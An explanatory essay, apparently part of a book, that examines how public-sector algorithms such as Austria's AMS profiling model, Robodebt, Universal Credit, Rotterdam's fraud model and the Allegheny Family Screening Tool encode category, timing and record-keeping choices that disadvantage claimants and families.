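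Predicting who will find work does not show whom training will help. The AMS planned to spend less on group C because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for people with poor prospects. *Algorithmic Profiling*, a study by the Austrian economic research institute WIFO, tested that belief and found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low predicted chances of finding work than for people with medium chances. It concludes that moving money from the low group to the medium group would not bring the expected gains. So even if every prediction had been right, the rule for allocating support rested on a weak assumption. Someone who accepts the "harsh reality" argument could use the same scores to give group C the most help.

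Synthesis reported that between 80 and 91 per cent of the people the model put in group A or C belonged there, depending on the group and version, judged by whether they met (group A) or missed (group C) the agency's own definition of work. These figures make the predictions look more impressive than they were. They leave out people who should have been in A or C but were put elsewhere, and Synthesis gave no figures for group B.

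Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the version for young adults from published figures and applied it to survey answers and official records for 678 job seekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014. The model misclassified about a third of the people in the test data. Of the people it rated as likely to find work soon, only half did, compared with 73 per cent in the official documentation.

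In this version, being a woman added 0.20 points. Care duties took off 1.05, again only for women, so a young mother scored 0.85 lower than an otherwise identical young father. The young women in the data did find work more often than the men, but the model exaggerated the difference. Among those who didn't find work, the model was more likely to have rated the women as good prospects, which would have given them lower priority for help. Achterhold and colleagues suggest that women may have taken more short-term jobs. If so, part of their apparent advantage comes from the 90-day rule, which counts a summer job as the same success as a long-term one.

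This evidence is limited because the researchers tested a simplified copy of the algorithm on a small sample from one city. They had to count anyone with at least one child as having care duties because the AMS had not published its definition. AMS advisers had already helped some people in the sample, which affected who found work. The AMS had also promised full support to everyone under 25 whatever their group, so the errors would have harmed these job seekers less than older ones.

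### What the Austrian courts decided

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021, when advisers would have had to use it. The authority found that no law gave the AMS sufficient permission for this kind of profiling. It also found that the system breached the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which largely forbids making important decisions about a person by automated processing alone. The AMS answered that its advisers made the final decision. A federal court agreed in December 2020 and lifted the ban.

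Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that judgment. Two weeks earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank that receives it relies on it heavily. The Austrian judges applied the same reasoning to job seekers. Even if an adviser had the formal right to choose the group, the score was still an automated decision if it mostly determined that choice. The lower court had not established how advisers would use the score.

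The lower court reconsidered the case and ruled for the AMS on 1 September 2025. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the judges found that advisers interviewed every job seeker first, were trained in what the score left out, and could change a job seeker's group without the software changing it back. The court also heard that people in group C would have kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures and lost only expensive specialist training. Critics had feared a greater loss, though some of those people may have needed specialist training most.

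Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) no longer has the algorithm that a court found compliant with the GDPR. It had to delete the data and the system in autumn 2020 and lost most of an investment of about €2.5 million, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports. Its head, Johannes Kopf, has ruled out a revival. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) nevertheless describes the judgment as supporting continued use of the tool. In five years of litigation, the courts considered whether the law permitted the tool and what role the adviser played. They did not have to decide whether 90 days is a sensible definition of success, or whether care duties should count only for women.

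### What the category "Asian" can hide

Austria's model used broad categories to calculate a score. Auditors also use broad categories to check whether a score is fair, and can miss a problem as a result. American hospitals, for example, usually record race in a handful of groups, so a patient whose family comes from India and one whose family comes from China are both recorded as "Asian".

Suppose a score finds 80 per cent of seriously ill Chinese patients and 60 per cent of seriously ill Indian patients, and a hospital sees equal numbers of both. If the hospital records both groups as Asian, the score finds 70 per cent of its seriously ill Asian patients. If the score also finds 70 per cent of seriously ill white patients, an auditor will correctly calculate that the rates for Asian and white patients are equal, even though the score misses a larger share of seriously ill Indian patients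 than of Chinese or white ones.

In *Coarse Race Data Conceals Disparities in Clinical Risk Score Performance* (2023), Rajiv Movva and colleagues tested whether risk scores perform differently for smaller groups within the same broad racial category. They tested five scores on three outcomes, using about 418,000 emergency department visits with records that divided patients into 26 finer groups. Performance varied significantly among the finer groups within a broad category, often more than it varied between broad categories. Earlier audits that compared only Black, white, Hispanic and Asian patients may therefore have understated how unequally the scores perform.

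Finer categories each contain fewer people, so estimates for them are less certain. If a hospital has records of 25 seriously ill Indian patients and the score flagged 20 of them, its true detection rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 90 per cent. Small groups are also easier to identify, which matters to people who have reason to fear the authorities. Analysts can still merge detailed groups later, but they can't recover detail the hospital never asked for.

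The federal government sets minimum race and ethnicity categories for federal statistics, and many other bodies copy them. From 1997, the standard used five racial categories and a separate question about Hispanic or Latino ethnicity. In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget combined the two questions and let people tick as many answers as they liked. It added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, whom the old standard counted as white. It also told agencies to collect more detail in most cases, such as Chinese, Filipino or Vietnamese under "Asian".

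The change makes some people easier to identify in the data and may hide others. Some Afro-Latino organisations objected that Black Latinos might tick only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question and so be missing from counts of Black people. The change also makes older and newer records inconsistent. A man of Lebanese descent may be recorded as white in a hospital's older files and Middle Eastern in its newer ones, and a model that uses race would treat him as two kinds of patient.

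Agencies originally had until March 2029 to comply. In September 2025 the budget office gave them six more months, and that December the government's chief statistician announced that the Trump administration was reviewing the 2024 changes. While agencies adopt the changes at different times, an analyst who links their files will find the same person in different categories.

### An annual income divided by 26

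Time periods can do as much harm as categories, and a clear example is the Australian scheme that became known as Robodebt. People in Australia who claim unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office mostly holds annual figures. From 2015 the government compared the two to look for people who had under-reported their earnings.

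When the figures did not match, the department asked the person to explain, sometimes about jobs they had left years before. If the person did not reply or could not find the payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly across the year:

assumed fortnightly income = annual income / 26

In an example with simplified rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and claimants lose 50 cents of it for each dollar they earn above A$150 a fortnight. Kim has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She reports everything correctly and earns A$26,000 over the year.

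| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's real earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings the software assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$600 | None |
| Benefit the software thinks she was due | A$175 | No claim |

The software treats her as if she earned A$850 more than the limit in each of the first 13 fortnights and should have lost A$425 each time. It bills her for 13 × A$425, or A$5,525, although she owes nothing. The software has moved half her wages from the months when she worked into the months when she did not.

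Averaging annual income across fortnights gives the right result for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It fails for students with summer jobs, casual workers and anyone who loses or finds a job during the year, and these are the people most likely to claim such benefits. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Somebody who claims all year, earning nothing in half the fortnights and A$400 in each of the others, should lose A$1,625 in benefits under these rules, but averaging the same income gives a reduction of only A$650. An annual figure can give an official a reason to ask about someone's income, but it can't show how much benefit the person was owed, because it doesn't show when the money was earned.

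Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but the scheme used it on a far larger scale, removed most of the human checking and left the public to prove the software wrong. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a former student, Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging alone was not valid. It stopped raising debts on that basis the same month.

A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. Lawyers in the responsible department had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 stated that no new legislation was needed. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

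The Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from around 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts, and paid A$112 million in compensation under a court-approved settlement in 2021. Evidence from the Royal Commission about what officials had known led the claimants' lawyers to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

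### Two paydays in one month

British employers report wages to the tax authority each time they pay their staff, which gave Britain data that Australia's officials lacked. The software for Universal Credit uses these reports to adjust the benefit every month. Claimants with one ordinary job do not have to send in payslips, and those whose hours fall get more help quickly.

The system's rules have to define whose income counts and what a month is. They treat a couple who live together as one unit and add their wages together. Other systems define the unit differently. One American child-welfare tool gives a whole household the score of its highest-scoring child, and poverty registers start by defining who belongs to a household. The month, called an assessment period, runs from the date of the claim, so it may not match the month for which an employer pays.

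Jacobs and Wallach take an example from Human Rights Watch. A woman receives a month's wages of £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 for the next month on 29 April. If her assessment period runs from 30 March to 29 April, it contains both payments, and the software counts £2,000 as her earnings for one month. This can happen even to people with a regular payday, because an employer who pays on the last day of the month often pays a day or two early when that day falls on a weekend.

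The benefit would go up the next month, which would contain no wages, but this would only partly make up for the loss, because many parents can earn a certain amount each month before their benefit falls and cannot carry over an unused allowance. Suppose the full benefit is £1,000, the allowance is £400 and the benefit falls by 55 pence for every pound earned above the allowance.

| | Benefit in first month | Benefit in second month | Total |
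|---|---|---|---|
| One wage in each month | £670 | £670 | £1,340 |
| Both wages in the first month | £120 | £1,000 | £1,120 |

The woman has earned the same amount but loses £220, which is 55 per cent of the allowance she could not use in the month without wages. She also has to get through a month on £120 in benefit after paying her rent as usual.

Four single mothers who had lost money in this way took the government to court. The government argued that an automated system needed a clear monthly rule, and that exceptions would mean expensive work by hand. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in the mothers' favour. It accepted the government's reading of the rules, but found that the government had acted irrationally by leaving this problem unsolved. New regulations that took effect that November allow officials to move one of two monthly wages into a different assessment period, so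 that each period contains one.

The regulations help only people whose employers pay them once a month. Sharon Pantellerisco, another single mother, worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage and got paid every four weeks. Universal Credit exempted people from a cap on their total benefits if they earned the equivalent of 16 hours a week at that wage, which came to

16 × 52 / 12 = 69.3 hours a month

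Universal Credit claimants in the UK are exempt from the benefit cap if they earn at least the equivalent of 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, measured by calendar month. Sharon Pantellerisco worked those hours at that wage, but her employer paid her every four weeks. Each payment covered only 64 hours, so she missed the monthly threshold in every month of the year except the one with two paydays. A colleague with the same hours and hourly wage who was paid by calendar month would have been exempt all year. The High Court ruled in her favour in 2020, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2021, holding that the government could reasonably keep its rule.

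## What do front-line staff write down, and what do they leave out?

Universal Credit's software gets its wage figures from employers' payrolls, but payrolls don't record a claimant's motivation or the state of a family's kitchen. Front-line staff have to decide what to write about these things, if anything. They are the officials who deal with the public and enter the records, such as caseworkers, call screeners and police officers.

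The political scientist Michael Lipsky called front-line staff "street-level bureaucrats". He argued that they must use their own judgement when applying a general policy to a complicated case, as Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues explain in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021). The researchers spent eight months at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, sitting in on 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people about four scoring tools that staff used daily. Their later work on caseworkers' notes about families gives several reasons why two workers might record the same visit differently.

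Limited time and the design of forms both affect what staff write down. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022) report in *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* that staff at a child welfare agency spent about half their working hours on documentation and could record a visit some time after it happened. The agency's guide for writing up a supervised visit between a parent and child had four headings: how the visit went, any concerns, the parent's contact with the child's carers, and special arrangements such as a no-contact order. It had no heading for the time the parent spent travelling by bus.

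Targets and fear of blame also affect what staff write down. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, studied notes by a team that helps parents get their children back. Managers judged the team by how many families it reunited, and the team had to send its notes to the district attorney's office when it recommended a reunion. The notes also protect staff if someone later questions a decision. The researchers found workers giving parents tasks mainly so that the file would show action. When a mother reported that her son had punched his teacher and was hitting other children on the head, the worker asked her to make sure he wasn't watching violent videos at night. The worker acknowledged only much later that the boy needed a psychological evaluation.

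Clients also choose what to disclose. One mother told her worker that she thought her home had rodents and that the landlord was slow to act. The worker rang the landlord, which helped, but then carried out a home safety assessment and permanently recorded the rodents as a risk on the mother's file. A parent who expects this may well not mention such problems.

Staff who know that their answers on a form will be used to calculate a score have one more reason to choose those answers carefully. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites fieldwork in which caseworkers adjusted what they entered because they thought a tool's result was wrong. This may have helped the family, but a developer who later trains a model on those entries can't tell which ones were adjusted.

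### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. Some investigations involved checking documents such as bank statements. In others, officers visited people's homes and reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

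Journalists from WIRED and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the model and published the results in March 2023, in an article that also appeared as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Obtaining the material took nearly two years. Lighthouse Reports sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe. The journalists contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam gave them full access. It released the source code, the list of features, its own performance tests and eventually the trained model.

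Rotterdam refused to release the training data, for privacy reasons, and sent a file of charts instead. When the journalists looked at the code behind the charts, they found the real data on individuals, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked them to delete the data. They decided that the public interest justified keeping it until they had published.

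The model used 315 features and 500 decision trees. Each tree was a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions, with each answer determining the next question. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the trees before it, and the software combined their results into a score between 0 and 1. The developers had trained the model on 12,707 people the city had already investigated, which creates separate problems. Each year the city ranked all recipients and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores.

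Fifty-four of the features, or 17 per cent, came from caseworkers' impressions. Staff recorded, for instance, whether somebody's clothing, make-up or hair was unsuitable for a job application, and how well the person could convince and influence others. Caseworkers had some reason to note this, since their job was to help people find work, but the city then used the same notes to look for fraud.

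### How a comment became a 1

The forms also had fields for general comments, but the model did not use the words in them. The software recorded only whether the caseworker had written anything.

| What the caseworker typed | What the model received |
|---|---|
| "shows desire to achieve results" | 1 |
| "shows no desire to achieve results" | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 |

Praise and criticism therefore had the same effect on the score. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that their notes would feed the model, so they had no reason to think about how a remark would affect the score.

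The 1 carries a little information, because it means a caseworker found something worth remarking on and had time to type it, but it partly reflects the caseworker. Lighthouse Reports found that people with weak Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", perhaps because they and their caseworkers had less to say to each other. In the profile of a migrant worker that the journalists tested, the missing comments slightly raised the score, making the worker look more suspicious.

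Another field held a code for each person's language, with 265 languages to choose from. About half of the people in the data had the code 0, and they were over-represented among the highest scores. The city did not know what 0 meant when the journalists asked.

### What moved the score

To isolate the effect of a feature, the journalists made copies of the training data in which only that feature differed. For gender, they scored everybody once as a man and once as a woman. They counted the top tenth of scores as high risk, as the city did. People were 1.25 times as likely to be rated high risk when scored as women as when scored as men. When the journalists changed all the Dutch-language features together, people were 2.22 times as likely to be rated high risk with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. Age had the largest effect, and young people scored highest.

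The journalists also took an invented person, a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, and changed him step by step into "Yusef", an immigrant from Iraq. In the table, position 1 is the lowest risk, and anyone with a position above about 27,000 was likely to be investigated.

| Change | Places moved | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 16,815 |
| He is a migrant who speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 3,396 | 20,211 |
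| He shares a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood | 5,245 | 25,456 |
| His caseworker doubts that he will find a job in the city | 3,290 | 28,746 |

The caseworker's opinion moves him past the cutoff. The same opinion would move somebody else by a different amount, because the answers to earlier questions in a decision tree determine which later questions apply. The positions are approximate because the journalists didn't have the city's real ranking, so they simulated 30,000 scores from the average and spread that the city gave them.

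Caseworkers' opinions also overlapped with the language features, because staff often judged that people who had not passed the Dutch requirement would take a long time to find work. If the city had deleted every language feature, some of the features' influence would probably have remained in those estimates.

The journalists could show how the score responded to each feature, but not whether people with high scores broke the rules more often, because Rotterdam withheld the results of its past investigations. According to the city's own tests, the model was 50 per cent better than random selection. When investigators picked recipients at random, they found a breach of the rules, which could be an honest mistake on a form, in about 21 per cent of cases. If the two figures are comparable, the model's rate would be about 32 per cent. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the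 city's performance chart for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the 50 per cent figure is right, but about two in three of the people the model picked would still have done nothing wrong.

Rotterdam changed the model's features four times and then stopped using the model in 2021. Government-backed auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of the data could lead to biased results, according to the Pulitzer Center's companion article about one claimant. The city accepted the journalists' overall findings. It also concluded that knowledge of Dutch was an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, and in 2023 it was working on a replacement for the model.

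### What child-welfare notes contain

Rotterdam discarded the text that staff had written and recorded only that they had written something. Saxena and colleagues' two studies of casenotes show what such text can contain. The 2022 study covered 9,719 entries about 310 families, and the 2023 study covered 12,391 entries about 462 families.

Both studies used topic models, programs that group words that tend to occur in the same documents. One group might contain "rent", "landlord" and "insurance". The researchers read the notes in which each group was most prominent, then named the group. In 2022 they let the program find the groups on its own, settled on 17 topics, and asked caseworkers whether their interpretations made sense. In 2023 they gave it some starting words, such as "drug" for risks in the family and "court" for official procedures, so that it would not miss less common subjects.

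The notes described much work that scoring tools leave out. Saxena and colleagues found accounts of staff driving children to visits, looking for beds and baby supplies, getting medical consent from birth parents for children in foster care, and explaining court hearings. A family may be doing better because a caseworker spent three weeks finding it a flat, but a tool that records only the parents' traits will attribute the improvement to them, or the lack of it when nobody finds a flat.

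The notes also included parents' reasons for missing visits or not starting services. One couple told their worker they were missing supervised visits with their son because they were trying to secure a stable home, which they believed the judge would want. Another mother hadn't started therapy because she was waiting for the service to call back. In a column for missed appointments or uncompleted services, these parents would look the same as parents who had lost interest. The difference matters because federal law generally requires states to move towards ending parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the past 22 months in foster care. Saxena and colleagues argue that the child-welfare system can itself add to a family's risks in this way, while most predictive tools measure risk only in the parents and children.

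These notes are still the caseworkers' accounts, and they contain only what a worker chose to report about parents. All of them came from the team that works on reuniting families. Software that rates the tone of a text classed 87 per cent of the sentences in the 2022 study as neutral, but a neutral sentence about rodents can still count against a mother. The researchers also had to choose a proxy when they sorted families into low, medium and high need. They used the number of recorded contacts with the agency, so a family that avoided its caseworker could look less needy than it was.

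Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend using notes to study how an agency works, and warn against training software on them to predict which parents will harm a child. This seems right, because a researcher can learn about the pressure on caseworkers from a defensive entry about violent videos, but software would probably treat the entry as a fact about the home.

### How far two readers agree

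When a record depends on judgement, two workers will sometimes record the same case differently. The share of cases on which they agree can make them look more consistent than they are. Suppose two social workers read the same 100 files and each mark ten families as high risk, but only three families are on both lists. They agree on those three and on the 83 families that neither marked, so their rate of agreement is 86 per cent. Yet they disagree about 14 of the 17 families that at least one of them marked.

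Researchers often use a figure called Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two people who each marked ten files at random would agree on 82 per cent of all the files on average. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

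*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of fieldwork at an agency where caseworkers, short of time and resources, collected the information that scoring tools needed. It reports that the tools led to inconsistent and unreliable decisions. The study describes how people worked and doesn't give a rate of agreement.

Moon and colleagues report how often a person and a computer agreed when reading case notes. They worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed in its care so long. Each family has a service plan with activities, such as learning to control anger. The researchers took 100 cases and asked the language model Llama 3.1 whether each note showed work towards an activity in the plan. One researcher read all 6,031 notes and answered the same question.

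| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | Irrelevant notes the model marked as relevant | Relevant notes the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

Agreement was lower in the longer cases, which the agency most wanted to understand. Some errors were technical. The model missed a note about a woman's hospital stay because it did not recognise the hospital's initials or "Form 1", a mental health care term. The researchers had also removed names for privacy, so when a plan required the father to do something, the model accepted a note about anybody doing it. They used a small version of Llama 3.1 that could run under the agency's privacy terms, without sending files to an outside company. Today's stronger models would probably make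 fewer such mistakes.

Other disagreements would remain because people were unsure of the answer themselves. One plan called for the parents to work with a family mediator. They were fighting, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up arranging visits between them. The researchers who worked at the agency said managers might not count this as progress on the plan, since mediation is not a caseworker's job, while front-line staff might, though they could also differ among themselves. Only one person labelled the full set of notes, so the kappas measure how closely the model matched that person's labels, and the study can't show how often two caseworkers would have agreed.

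### Whether language models bring the context back

The Canadian notes contain things that the agency's structured plans miss. Except in the longest cases, only about half to two-thirds of the notes at any stage concerned an activity in the plan. In the longest cases, the share fell in the second half of the case, often because something new had happened. For example, a parent whose plan was to communicate better with a child might be placed under house arrest and be unable to visit. A model that sorts notes by subject could alert a supervisor that a plan is out of date, and the practitioners on the research team thought this would be useful.

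Moon and colleagues had the model summarise each note and then answer from its summary. The caseworker had already chosen which details of the visit to write down, and the summary kept only some of those. A supervisor who reads only the final yes or no, and not the file, therefore misses details that the caseworker recorded but the summary or the answer left out.

Using a language model to read caseworkers' comments would also have mixed effects in a system like Rotterdam's. The model could easily tell "shows desire to achieve results" from "shows no desire to achieve results", which would fix the fault in the comment field. But the caseworker's opinion of a claimant would also have more influence on the result, and that opinion may be unfair or unrelated to fraud.

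British councils now use AI at an earlier point, to record conversations between social workers and clients and turn them into notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, found such tools in use in 85 local authorities, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, as CASCAIDr (2026) reports. Many of the social workers were enthusiastic and said the tools saved them time. Keir Starmer has claimed that AI could "almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork".

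A recording can keep, in the client's own words, a remark that a tired worker would have forgotten by the evening. But the note in the file is usually shorter than the conversation, and software now does the first selection of what to keep. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* describes tools that format documents for existing public-sector systems, so the old headings still shape the new notes. An audio recording also misses whatever nobody says aloud. The American casenotes describe a home with no beds for the children, and a child with clenched fists at the doctor's. A social worker has to add such details by hand, and may not if the draft already looks complete.

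The tools can also add things that never happened. CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. An invented warning may be harder for a later reader to notice than an omission because it looks like any other entry, and a developer could later use it as a feature.

Social workers are supposed to catch these errors. They accept full responsibility for the notes but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are, according to the institute's report, as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. One worker may therefore correct a mistake that a colleague would let through. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that they could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors left in the notes. This risk gives them a new reason to write defensively.

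Social workers can describe in interviews the kinds of error they have noticed, but not how many they have missed. To find out whether the tools lose less information than people do, researchers would have to compare recordings of meetings with both the tools' notes and social workers' own notes of the same meetings. Councils would need to keep the recordings, and clients might say less if they did.

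## Why do people who use public services leave more data behind?

Jails, benefits offices and public clinics record information about the people they deal with in the course of their work. A client who knows that the council keeps recordings can choose to say less, but people have no such choice about these routine records. Those who can pay for help leave fewer of them, since a private therapist does not report appointments to the county. An agency that builds a model from its own files therefore has much more data about people who have depended on public services than about everyone else.

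Two hypothetical mothers, Dana and Claire, both became depressed after having a baby, and both see a therapist every week. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for Dana's sessions, so the county has a record of them. Claire has private insurance through her employer, so the county has no record of hers. Later, somebody reports each of them for leaving a toddler alone. A model with a feature for past mental health treatment receives a 1 for Dana and a 0 for Claire. Claire's 0 means only that the county has no record, but it affects her score as if she had never needed treatment.

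Since 1998, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has kept a data warehouse on people who use its human services. It links records from child welfare, the county jail, juvenile probation, public benefits and publicly funded mental health care. The county has built prediction tools on these records, including one that helps staff decide which reports about children to investigate and another that helps decide which homeless people get housing support first. A long file tends to make a child protection investigation more likely, but it also tends to move a homeless person up the queue for housing support.

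### How the Family Screening Tool works

When somebody calls Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help make this decision since August 2016. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology developed it with the county. Much of what outsiders know about its design comes from *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation of statisticians. State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, so the tool matters mainly for less serious allegations of neglect.

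The county wants to know whether a child is in danger, but the label records whether officials remove the child to foster care within two years of the call. Because officials decide which children to remove, the model can reproduce any difference in how they treat families, which is another example of label bias. The label also misses children who suffer harm that officials never discover.

The auditors received data with roughly 800 variables, including earlier reports about the family, time in jail, juvenile probation, mental health treatment and birth records. The model converts a total of weighted features into a probability, as the Austrian model for job seekers did. To set the weights, the software looks for the smallest value of

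prediction error + penalty × sum of the sizes of all the weights

The developers used a method called the lasso, which penalizes the weight given to each feature, so features that add little end up with a weight of zero. A larger penalty removes more features, and the developers chose the largest one that kept the model's performance close to the best they could get. In the version the auditors examined, only three of the mental health variables still had any weight.

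For the first version, the developers used a threshold to decide which features to keep. In a footnote, they called it "rather arbitrary" and the result of "trial and error". The auditors point out that such a threshold could determine whether a parent's psychiatric diagnosis affects the chance of an investigation. A county council would probably expect to debate this if somebody proposed it as a written policy.

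The software then turns each child's probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5 per cent of the child records in the developers' test data, which came from calls between 2010 and 2014. A score of 20 means that a child's estimated risk is as high as that of the top 5 per cent of those records. It does not mean that removal is nearly certain, since officials removed fewer than half of the children with that score.

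### One score for a whole household

A call often concerns several children, so the county had to decide how to combine their scores. The auditors applied the rules below, which they believed were still in use in 2023.

| Label | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | At least one person scores 18 or more, and at least one child is under 16 | Staff investigate unless a supervisor overrides the rule |
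| Low risk | Every score is 12 or lower, and every child is at least 7 | The tool recommends no investigation |
| No label | Everyone else | The call screener decides |

The auditors give an example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The county has recorded the youngest as the alleged victim, but under its rule the whole family is high risk. A screener who saw only the youngest child's score would see a 5, near the bottom of the scale, and one who saw all three scores would know that the high one belonged to the teenager.

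It makes sense to look at the whole household because an investigator may find that a child whom the caller didn't mention is the one in danger. The county already required staff to assess every child on a report before it had the tool, and its documents call the choice of alleged victim "somewhat arbitrary". But using the highest score among the children makes large families look riskier, even if no individual child's risk has changed.

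By design, about 15 per cent of children score 18 or more. If the scores of brothers and sisters were unrelated, the chance that at least one of n children scored that high would be

1 − 0.85^n

If 15 per cent of children score 18 or above and each child's score is independent, the chance that at least one child in a household scores that high is 15 per cent with one child, 39 per cent with three and 56 per cent with five. The real increase is smaller because siblings share parents and a family history, so their scores tend to be similar. The share of households with a child scoring 18 or above is still larger than 15 per cent.

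The auditors calculated that the rule would have labelled 33 per cent of Black households high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. When they looked at children individually, they found similar shares of both groups at every score except 1 and 20. Family size doesn't explain the whole difference, because Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children.

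The developers had mostly reported how well the tool predicted outcomes for individual children. When the auditors tested it as the county used it, with one result per household, they sometimes found worse predictions and larger racial gaps. An agency that wants to know how well its tool works should therefore test the final label that staff see, as well as the probability used to calculate it.

### Records that never expire

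Some of the variables show whether a person has ever appeared in certain records. A stay in the county jail counts even if it led to no conviction. Enrolling in Medicaid counts as eligibility for public benefits even if the person never saw a doctor. The auditors counted how many of the households reported to the hotline between 2010 and 2014 had members in such records. They classified a household as Black if the records listed at least one Black person in it.

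| Someone in the household was ever in | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits records | 97% | 80% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |

Nearly every household in the first row has a benefits record, so it may be more useful to compare the households without one. Only 3 per cent of Black households had no record, compared with 20 per cent of the others. If a model lowers the score of families without a record, few Black families can gain from it. These percentages cover only families who had already been reported, and the shares among all families in the county would be different.

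The benefits figures are also of little use for understanding the scores of the version that the auditors tested, because the county had dropped some benefits variables after the first version. It dropped them because the format of the data changed, which therefore determined whether a family's use of benefits could count against it.

The auditors measured the effect of mental health records more directly by comparing people whose recorded features were identical except that the alleged perpetrator in one case had a history of mental health or addiction treatment in the county's files. The person with that marker scored between 0 and 3 points higher. If Claire's child scores 16, Dana's could score from 16 to 19, and a score of 18 is enough to trigger an investigation. Parents who seek treatment for an illness may be safer than parents who ignore it, but parents who ignore it have no treatment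 record to raise the score.

### What happened when the auditors removed data

The county said in 2018 that it wanted to "make decisions based on as much information as possible". To find out how much the extra information helped, the auditors retrained the model without certain variables and compared its AUC with the original's. AUC here is the chance that the model ranks a child whom officials later removed from home above one whom they did not.

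With all its data, the model had an AUC of 0.739, meaning that it ranked a child who was removed from home above one who was not in about 739 of every 1,000 such pairs. The AUC was 0.737 without the juvenile probation data and also 0.737 without the "ever in" variables. Leaving out the mental health data made similarly little difference. Even when the auditors left out all three, the AUC fell by less than 0.01.

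The county could have left out these records with almost no loss in performance, by the measure the developers had used to build the model. This is the audit's most useful finding because it undermines the usual defence of a sensitive variable, that predictions would suffer without it. The choice between the two models therefore depends on other considerations, such as whether a juvenile offence should still count against someone who is now a parent.

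The benefits of removing the data were modest too. Among reports that listed five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4 per cent of Black households and 30 per cent of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the "ever in" variables, the gap was 15.6 points. The remaining variables probably contain much of the same information. For example, a teenager on probation may also have been the subject of several earlier child welfare reports, which the model can use instead.

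An agency that tests only the AUC can also miss changes that matter to particular families. The AUC averages over all pairs of children, while the county's rule depends on who scores 18 or more. When the auditors dropped the probation data, the AUC barely changed, but the tool labelled over 10 per cent fewer families with a probation record as high risk.

The auditors examined a version of the tool that the county was using in July 2021 and lacked the training data for the first and third versions. They sent the county their findings twice in early 2023 and had received no comments when they published. Their tests show how the design affected scores and recommendations, but not whether the tool made children safer or whether staff had made better decisions without it.

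### The county's defence

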